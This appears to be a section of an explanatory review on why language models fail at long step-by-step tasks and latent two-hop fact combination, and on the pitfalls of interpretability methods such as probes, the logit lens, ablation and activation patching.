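*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to separate out the effect of answer length. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

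The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty. On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

Compounding errors can also produce a sharp collapse. At an error rate of 1 percent per move, a model would complete 73 percent of five-disk puzzles, 8 percent of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk puzzles. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten. Random sampling of tokens wasn't the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with sampling turned off, slightly fewer than with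 it on.

The answers in the original study listed only moves, so an error could come from choosing a bad move or from losing track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) has models write the resulting state after every move, which lets researchers tell the two causes apart.

### How many steps before accuracy falls to half?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured reliability on a task similar to the cup-tracking problem. A model had to turn one arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours, and the researchers measured difficulty by the minimum number of swaps needed. For 12 models, accuracy with written reasoning fell to 50 percent when the minimum was between 19 and 31 swaps. The researchers call this point the deterministic horizon.

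For GPT-4o, they fitted a model in which the chance of an error rises with each step d:

ε(d) = 0.02 + 0.001 d

The chance of no error in m steps is then at most

exp(−0.02 m − 0.001 m(m + 1)/2)

A constant error rate of 3.1 percent would also give 50 percent at 22 steps, but it fits the other lengths less well:

| Shortest solution | GPT-4o | Rising error rate | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
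| 10 | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| 22 | about 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| 50 | under 10% beyond this length | 10% | 21% |

The researchers chose the formula's two numbers to fit these results, so the close match isn't an independent test. But a statistical test favoured the rising rate over a constant one.

They then gave the models an exact search program. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the difference was large:

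| Model | Reasoning alone | Told the shortest length | With the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 93.1% |

The solver does the whole puzzle, so the remaining errors come from passing the problem to it and copying the answer back. The comparison therefore shows the most that a tool could contribute. Solver access helped at every length tested, so the horizon isn't a point where tools suddenly become worthwhile. The horizon also depends on the accuracy required. For 95 percent accuracy, GPT-4o's would be between two and three steps.

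Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the architecture, and suggest that attention becomes less focused as the written reasoning gets longer. In open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more diffuse. But they estimate that the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11 percent of the rise in errors, and they didn't measure the rest of the proposed mechanism. Storage isn't the problem either, since by their formula the attention capacity of a model like GPT-4o is far above the 44 bits needed to specify an arrangement of 16 items.

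Their other main evidence is that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. This can't establish a limit on the architecture, because the theorems on chain of thought imply that some transformer can track the arrangement indefinitely. One small model may not have learned to do so from 5,000 examples. The task also requires finding the swaps, so some errors may be failures of search rather than tracking.

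### Right once or right every time

The strongest models of late 2026 still fail on short, simple tasks, though rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models without tools on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The chance of getting all 16 answers right across four runs of each variant in a family averaged 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent.

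The researchers ran each question six times and calculated the probability that four runs drawn from the six would all be correct. One wrong answer in six lowers this from 1 to 1/3, since only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude it. They then multiplied the probabilities for the four variants together.

If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61 percent of the time. The top models got all 16 right much more often than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A model that failed one variant usually got the other three right every time, so it usually didn't lack the skill the family tested.

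These percentages describe only simple questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly, because Kelly and colleagues excluded the rest. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8 percent of the time, but the study didn't test them for consistency over 16 answers.

More reasoning made the models more consistent, but mainly on text and symbols. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of families with all 16 answers right changed like this:

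| Type of task | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. Most often, the models misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Reasoning probably helps so little here because it adds computation but no new view of the picture. If a model has encoded two overlapping keys as one, it will usually repeat the mistake when it writes out the count. By contrast, in 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the smaller models worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

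## Why can a model know two facts and fail to combine them?

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Texas, which the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity. The reasoning is latent if the model has to answer without writing "Texas" first.

Models often fail to combine two facts even when they know both. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 questions that required combining two facts. The models answered nearly every single-hop question correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the combined ones. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge, the intermediate fact needed to reach the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

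A model can answer a two-fact question correctly without combining the facts. It may have seen "Austin" near "Dallas" many times, or it may have guessed a popular name. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the wording. For example, it dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono, for any model that also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) instead left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The safest method is to teach the model invented facts.

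### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question and found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

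Replacing the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce that answer, so the model must have used the state to find the capital. It also had a shortcut that worked alongside the two steps.

This is good evidence that a model can combine two facts internally, but not that it usually does. The researchers say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those.

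### Does the first hop finish too late?

A network can look up the second fact only after it has found the bridge. Vectors move only up through the layers, so the second fact has to be stored above the layer where the bridge appears. If "John Lennon" appears at layer 20 and the fact about his wife is stored in layer 10, the network can't look it up because layer 10 has already run.

Biran and colleagues looked for this problem in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used a method called Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the vector encodes. They looked for the bridge at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") and for the answer at the end of the question. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, each first appeared at these layers on average:

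| | Bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered correctly | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Question answered wrongly | 11.9 | 17.2 |

As the layer-order account predicts, the bridge, the entity that links the two facts, appears in the early layers and the answer appears after it. In only four of the six models did the bridge appear later on questions the model failed than on those it answered correctly. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier on the failed questions.

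The researchers tested this account more directly with a method they called back-patching. They recorded a vector from a later layer, ran the same question again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position, so that it went through the layers in between a second time. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

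These figures are generous, and some of the successes could be luck, because a question counted as fixed if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations. Back-patching also isn't a practical repair, because nobody knows in advance which combination to use. But the patched vector contained only what the model had computed from the same question, so at least some of these failures happened because of where in the network the computation took place.

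### When the bridge outscores the answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, propose that the bridge competes with the answer. They studied questions with a different word order, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". Because of the causal mask, the vector at "mother" doesn't depend on later words, so it is the same as in the simpler question "Mozart's mother is". In the upper layers, this vector therefore already favours "Maria", the mother's name. When attention at the end of the question copies from those layers, it supplies the bridge but also raises the logit of "Maria".

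They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions in which all the entities were people, and compared the correct answer with two likely mistakes:

| Answer the model favoured | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Leopold | 52.3% |
| Bridge | Maria, Mozart's mother | 42.4% |
| Second relation applied to the first person | Constanze, Mozart's wife | 5.3% |

When the model favoured the bridge, its prediction depended more on the upper layers at "mother". The copying happened around layer 28, with only a few layers left. Those layers raised the logit of "Leopold", but they raised the logit of "Maria" more.

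This partly agrees with the layer-order account, since the bridge arrives late in both. But Biran and colleagues suspect the remaining layers lack the second fact, while Yu and colleagues find that they have it but use it too weakly. The small models that answered "Denmark" made the error that interference predicts, but a model that finds the bridge and then can't look up the second fact might also output the bridge.

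Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called back attention, which lets lower layers attend to upper-layer vectors from other positions. It improved four language models on five reasoning datasets. This improvement doesn't settle the disagreement, because giving lower layers access to the bridge should help under either explanation.

Both accounts assume that the model finds the bridge before the answer, but this doesn't seem to hold for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. In four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge was readable at the first entity only from layer 5.6. The paper found no such inversion in two-hop questions. It suggests that early layers recall many related entities at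 once and later attention selects among them. An answer that appears before its bridge could also come from a memorised link between the first entity and the answer.

### Facts from separate documents

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented pairs of facts so that models could not have already memorised the link between them. In a typical pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs, with the two facts in separate documents and 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, which requires both facts, and its answer, as examples of the task. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

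The models recalled the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they didn't. Llama's loss on the correct answers was about the same as its loss on answers shuffled among the questions, so it hadn't even partly learned to combine the facts without writing out the steps.

The researchers then varied how the models got the facts, mainly using Llama 3 8B:

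| Source of the two facts | Immediate two-hop answers |
|---|---|
| Separate training documents | Chance |
| Separate documents, with the first fact in lower layers and the second in higher ones | Close to chance |
| Separate documents, with extra training to represent the bridge at layer 10 | Chance |
| The same training document | Above chance |
| Both in the prompt | Above chance |
| First fact invented, second a real fact from pretraining | About 20% |

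The second row is the strongest evidence that layer order isn't a complete explanation. To control where the model stored each fact, the researchers trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but having the facts in the right order didn't help. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so wrong ordering alone should leave accuracy at around 50 percent.

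A model may answer correctly without combining two facts if they appeared in the same training document. If one text says that Russ married Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, then "Russ" is part of the context when the model learns to predict "Showing", so training can link the two directly. The researchers kept the facts in that order because, given the reversal curse, a text with "Showing" before "Russ" wouldn't teach the link. Such direct links complicate any test on real facts, since people tend to write related facts down together.

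The last row of the table is better evidence that the model combined facts. For example, the model learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and it already knew who created Scala. No training text could have linked the person to the creator. The model knew about 65 percent of the real facts, so the 20 percent in that row is nearly a third of what was possible.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail because training never connects the bridge's two roles, as an output and as an input. When the model learns who Russ married, it learns to produce a vector that leads to the output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the vector it forms when reading "Hay". Training doesn't require these vectors to match. Wang and Sun blame a similar inconsistency for the reversal curse. A model that writes "Hay" as an intermediate step avoids the problem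 because the name becomes an ordinary input token.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports the idea that the form of the vector matters. It compared methods for editing a fact in a model's weights, and checked whether the vector at the bridge position then resembled the one the model forms when it reads the new entity's name. With three of the methods, models answered 36 to 45 percent of two-hop questions when the resemblance held through most of the relevant layers, and 14 to 24 percent otherwise. But it also found that for unedited facts in Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens almost never shows the bridge entity at that position. The logit lens should show the entity's name if the vector is ready to output it, so the mismatch may not be exactly the one that Balesni and colleagues describe.

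### Practice as a second hop

The experiments with invented facts leave a puzzle, which Balesni and colleagues themselves found surprising: why should one real fact make such a difference? Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a possible answer. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. The new questions in the test then fell into four groups:

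| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Some success, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

So the model needs training in using the second fact as a second hop. The researchers found that when the model recalls a single fact, it has the answer by layer 5, and the layers above only convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduces what they do almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, these upper layers have to look up a second fact, starting from an internal vector for the bridge. They learn to do this only for facts that have served as the second hop in training.

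The invented pairs in Balesni and colleagues' test belong in the bottom row of this table because the models had never used either fact in a two-hop question. But a real fact about Scala has probably served as a second hop somewhere in the pretraining text. If this is the explanation, models should fail on the opposite arrangement, with a real first fact and an invented second one, which Balesni and colleagues didn't test.

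Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same dependence on practice in ordinary sentences. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Models trained only on the biographies correctly answered 97 percent of single-hop questions but about 1 percent of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding two-hop sentences about some of the people raised two-hop accuracy for those people to as much as 76 percent, even for those whose questions the researchers had left out of fine-tuning. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 percent. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

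Zhang and colleagues' best remedy was to make the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The network then processes the bridge with the same weights that it uses to look up a fact from a name, so every fact is available for both hops. This is similar to back-patching, but it is built into the network and used during training. The looped network succeeded on all four groups of questions. An ordinary network could also improve if the researchers trained its upper layers on single facts presented as internal vectors, so the problem is that ordinary networks have difficulty learning to combine facts. Giving each layer its own weights makes this failure likely.

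### Both facts in the prompt

A fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it, but attention in any layer can read a fact from the prompt. Facts from the prompt should therefore be easier to combine. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in large open models with written reasoning turned off. For facts in the weights, they used only chains of facts in which the model knew every fact. For facts in the prompt, they gave every entity an invented name and added 16 similar chains as decoys.

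In tests on two-hop questions, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined facts from the prompt 100 percent of the time, but facts from memory only 37 to 64 percent of the time. With four hops, accuracy from memory fell to 12 percent or less. When the facts were in the prompt, Kimi still answered 81 percent of four-hop questions correctly, but only 29 percent of six-hop questions.

Two hops can still be hard when the facts are in the prompt. In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes. The same models could name a neighbour of a given node at least 99 percent of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. With three neighbours per node on average, roughly one node in seven is two steps away, so some of these scores are no better than random choice. The node labels were random pairs of letters, and the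 models also had to exclude direct neighbours, which the questions about real relations didn't require.

Smaller models can fail even when the prompt is very simple. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The prompt, about 100 tokens long, gave the birth years of three people, then named three more and said whose birth year each of them shared. For example, it might say that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, then ask for Bob's year.

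Guessing among the three years gives 33.3 percent accuracy. Almost every model scored within five points of that, although all were at least 99 percent accurate when the prompt stated the year directly. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 percent. A model would get that score if it followed both hops on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

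These were base models. The larger models in Detkov and colleagues' test had also been trained further after pretraining, and they answered every two-hop question about facts in the prompt correctly. The 8-billion-parameter models therefore seem to be weak at this because ordinary pretraining teaches the skill late. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, before the model has absorbed most of its knowledge.

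### Leading models without written steps

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), the questions link facts through numbers, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent, and the facts have so little to do with each other that memorised links are unlikely. The models had to answer immediately:

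| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4, so progress hasn't been steady. The Gemini result is less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its answer to prevent it from reasoning and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but it may still have reasoned undetected in a few cases. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after this test.

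In a second set of questions, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. It was right 7.3 percent of the time when asked to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89 to 36 percent. The models can recall two facts and combine them, but they have much more trouble using a value they have just computed to look up something else. Zhang and colleagues' small network failed at the same step.

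In the main test, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro a further aid, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two hops and Claude Opus 4 scored 17 percent. The count contains no information about the answer, and it adds positions but no layers. At least some of the failures without it must therefore have a cause other than a lack of layers.

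## How good is the evidence that a given component causes a failure?

Researchers have attributed miscounts to a late MLP block and failures on two-hop questions to the order of layers. Claims like these rest mostly on probes, the logit lens, ablation and patching, and each method can lead researchers to the wrong component or to a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of comparisons, found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper shows that a simple probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews with some success from a BERT model with random weights. It recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised network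 to see how much of the result depends on what the model learned.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe is a trained model, so it can learn a task that the network never did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict such labels only by memorising them. Subtracting its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real task gives its selectivity. These are the results for parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model:

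| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The control shows how much the neural network can memorise; without it, the two probes look equally good. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

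Random labels don't rule out that a probe is reading a different quantity that varies with the one of interest. In a list of identical one-token words, each extra word makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that read only the prompt's length would recover the count perfectly. This weakens the evidence from the lists of apples, but not the evidence from Garcia's animal passages, which varied in length.

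*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in probes that predicted which vectors from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched in. Vectors from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. In the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes beat their controls.

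Passing such controls still doesn't show that the model uses the information. When Dai and Fan changed a readable count, the answer almost never changed.

### When the logit lens misreads a layer

The logit lens leaves out everything that the later layers would add, including anything they add to every prompt. Suppose, in an invented example, that a middle vector gives "12" a logit of 5 and "8" a logit of 4, and the later layers always raise the logit of "8" by 3. The lens shows "12" and the model answers "8" because of an adjustment that the later layers make for every prompt, but the difference can look as if a later layer had overturned a decision.

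*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found that the logit lens's biases can be large. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

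A constant bias in the lens would produce the pattern seen in the trace of Llama-3.2-1B, where the lens showed 12 before layer 14 for every list from 8 to 15 apples. The tuned lens corrects for such a bias by fitting a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, then decoding Ah + b in place of the layer's vector h. Running a tuned lens on the same lists would help show whether 12 was ever the model's leading candidate.

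A correct answer in the logit lens still shows that the vector encodes the answer in a direction the model later decodes, which a successful probe doesn't show (*Overthinking the Truth*, 2023). A wrong or meaningless answer shows much less, because only the last layers have to use the output's directions (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026).

### Other layers can compensate for an ablation

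A small effect from removing a component doesn't show that the component was unimportant, because later components can compensate. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found compensation after ablating whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for single heads in several models, though the repair was usually incomplete. When Venkatesh removed the layer-14 block from Llama-3.2-1B, the answer for ten apples stayed at 8, but other layers may have supplied that 8 only because the block was missing.

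*The Hydra Effect* also reports that late MLP blocks tend to lower the logit of whichever token ranks highest. A block that lowers the logit of a correct count may therefore do the same to correct answers of every kind. Datta and colleagues could test this by measuring the same blocks on questions the model answered correctly.

A large effect can mislead too, because the altered network may behave in ways it normally never does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce vectors outside the network's usual range. Some of these changes are harmless, while others activate hidden pathways that give the expected result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network, researchers don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason.

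### Patching can activate a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how this happens. It copies its input x into two of its three hidden units, h₁ and h₃, and keeps h₂ at zero. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂:

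| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is always zero in normal use. The patch still changes the output to 5, as if this direction carried the input, because it takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁ and moves part of it into h₂.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentences introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and broke off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". The patches were meant to reduce the lead of "Mary" over "John". Patching all the activations of one MLP block increased the lead by 8 percent. Patching a single learned direction within those activations cut it by 46.7 percent, but by only 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that can't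 affect the block's output. A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check, so patching a subspace can also find a real mechanism.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that in the tiny network, h₃ would fail the check even though it carries the input, because removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. They also point out that the learned direction in GPT-2's MLP block changed the preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large change in the logits matters even when the answer stays the same, because several components often share a task.

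Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing any learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the tiny network, the misleading direction contributes +4, the direction that contrasts h₁ with h₂ contributes −4, and h₃ contributes +4, for a total of 4. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

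In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change the answer on film reviews moved it three times as far as replacing the entire final state did. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect removed most of this excess across the models tested. Comparing the effect of a part with that of the whole makes GPT-2's MLP block suspect, but it wouldn't reveal the misleading direction in the tiny network, where both effects are 4.

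### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces some behaviour on its own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

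Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so the XOR counts don't show how many explanations a language model's miscount would have. But a circuit that reproduces a miscount perfectly may not be the one responsible for it.

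Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or correct an error may not need a unique explanation, but someone who claims that a particular block causes the error has to rule out other explanations.

### One taxi model, two readings

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each text gave a start, a destination and the turns between them as compass directions. The best model was trained on random walks through the streets. Its top prediction for the next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection with 99 percent accuracy.

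The model did badly on other tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the model passed this test only about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the routes it generated, the map had streets pointing in impossible directions. Replacing three quarters of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked least likely reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 51 percent. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent. To check whether a correct map with occasional slips could explain the result, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

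Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a direction for each intersection in the random-walk model's internal vectors and tested whether the model used these directions. When they subtracted the direction for the taxi's position and added the one for another intersection, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 percent of 200 test scenes. With a random intersection's direction, the figure was 8 percent.

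They traced the errors to interference. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap. When a ride has already lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens. A wrong intersection can then become the most active one, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the points along ordinary rides, but 5.4 percent of the points along rides in the test used to produce the distorted map.

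Continuously strengthening the model's representation of the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. Because this intervention supplies the correct position, it shows that the model uses its representation of position, but not why that representation was wrong. A more specific test removed the activation for the wrong intersection, which reduced the probability of illegal moves by 55 percent in one type of failure.

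The measurements in the two studies don't conflict, and both found that the position was readable. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a model has recovered the map by what it generates, and the random-walk model still fails by that standard. But their inference that the map is incoherent looks wrong for this model. Their check with random errors doesn't rule out a good map, because the errors that Beckmann and colleagues found are not random. They cluster in unusual situations and depend on which intersections overlap.

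The original reading may still be right for the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13 and 17 percent of intersections in those models, compared with 99.6 percent in the random-walk model.

### A test order for one wrong answer

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, separates the stages at which a researcher can intervene. The seven "tapes" in this scheme hold the raw text, the token history, the tokenizer's rules, the model's weights, its working vectors, the scores with the selected token, and the displayed text. A system is sensitive to an intervention at a stage if the intervention changes its error rate:

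Δ = error rate before − error rate after

If a model miscounts letters in 40 of 100 words, and in only 25 after a change in tokenization, the error rate has fallen by 0.15, which is Δ. Tokenization isn't necessarily the only cause, because a change at one stage affects every later stage. Boman reports no experiments, but the scheme could be used to investigate why a model counts two r's in "strawberry".

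To test whether tokenization causes a model to miscount the r's in "strawberry", researchers can first vary the tokenization while keeping the text the same, for example by supplying single-letter tokens in place of "st", "raw" and "berry". Putting hyphens between the letters is easier, but it also changes the text. A better answer with single-letter tokens would show that the form of the input matters, but not that the original tokens lacked the information, because a model that had learned how many r's each token contains could add 0, 1 and 2.

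The next step is to look for the count inside the model with a linear probe. The probe is trained on other words, with word length balanced across counts, and compared with probes trained on random labels and on a randomised network. If the probe outputs 3, the network contains the right count. If it fails, the count may be absent or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The next step is to intervene on the suspected component. An experimenter can first replace its whole state with its state on a word that contains a different number of the letter being counted, then try changing it only along a learned direction, and compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size. The test should include words that the model already counts correctly, since a change that merely favours "3" would fix "strawberry" and break other answers.

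The next test is to change the decoding while keeping the logits fixed. Restricting the output to digits shows whether "3" already had a higher logit than "2" at the point where the model began its answer with some other token. If the model writes out the letters before counting, another test is to replace its spelling with a wrong one. If the count changes to match, the model is using what it wrote.

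Finally, repeat the tests on another model, since reversing a late MLP block corrected far fewer miscounts in Gemma than in Qwen.

### Do findings in small models apply to frontier models?

Outsiders can't probe or patch a model whose weights are private, so they usually study an open one instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about a passage and compared how strongly each one favoured "yes". They then removed one sentence at a time from the passage and compared how much each model's preference changed.

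The researchers measured agreement with r², which is 1 when one model's values are a perfect linear function of another's. Between open and closed models, the median was 0.67 for the preferences but 0.40 for the effects of removing a sentence. So models that give similar answers often depend on different parts of the text. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared only questions with the same correct answer. It reversed when both models were right, but that is little evidence that models depend on the same parts of the text when they are wrong.

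Similar internals aren't conclusive evidence either. Average attention patterns agreed closely across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but barely predicted which sentences mattered. Removing a sentence tests the influence of the input rather than of a component, so the study doesn't directly measure whether a faulty MLP block in one model has a counterpart in another. Its closed models were also well behind those of late 2026, and it excluded Claude and GPT-5 because their token probabilities weren't available.

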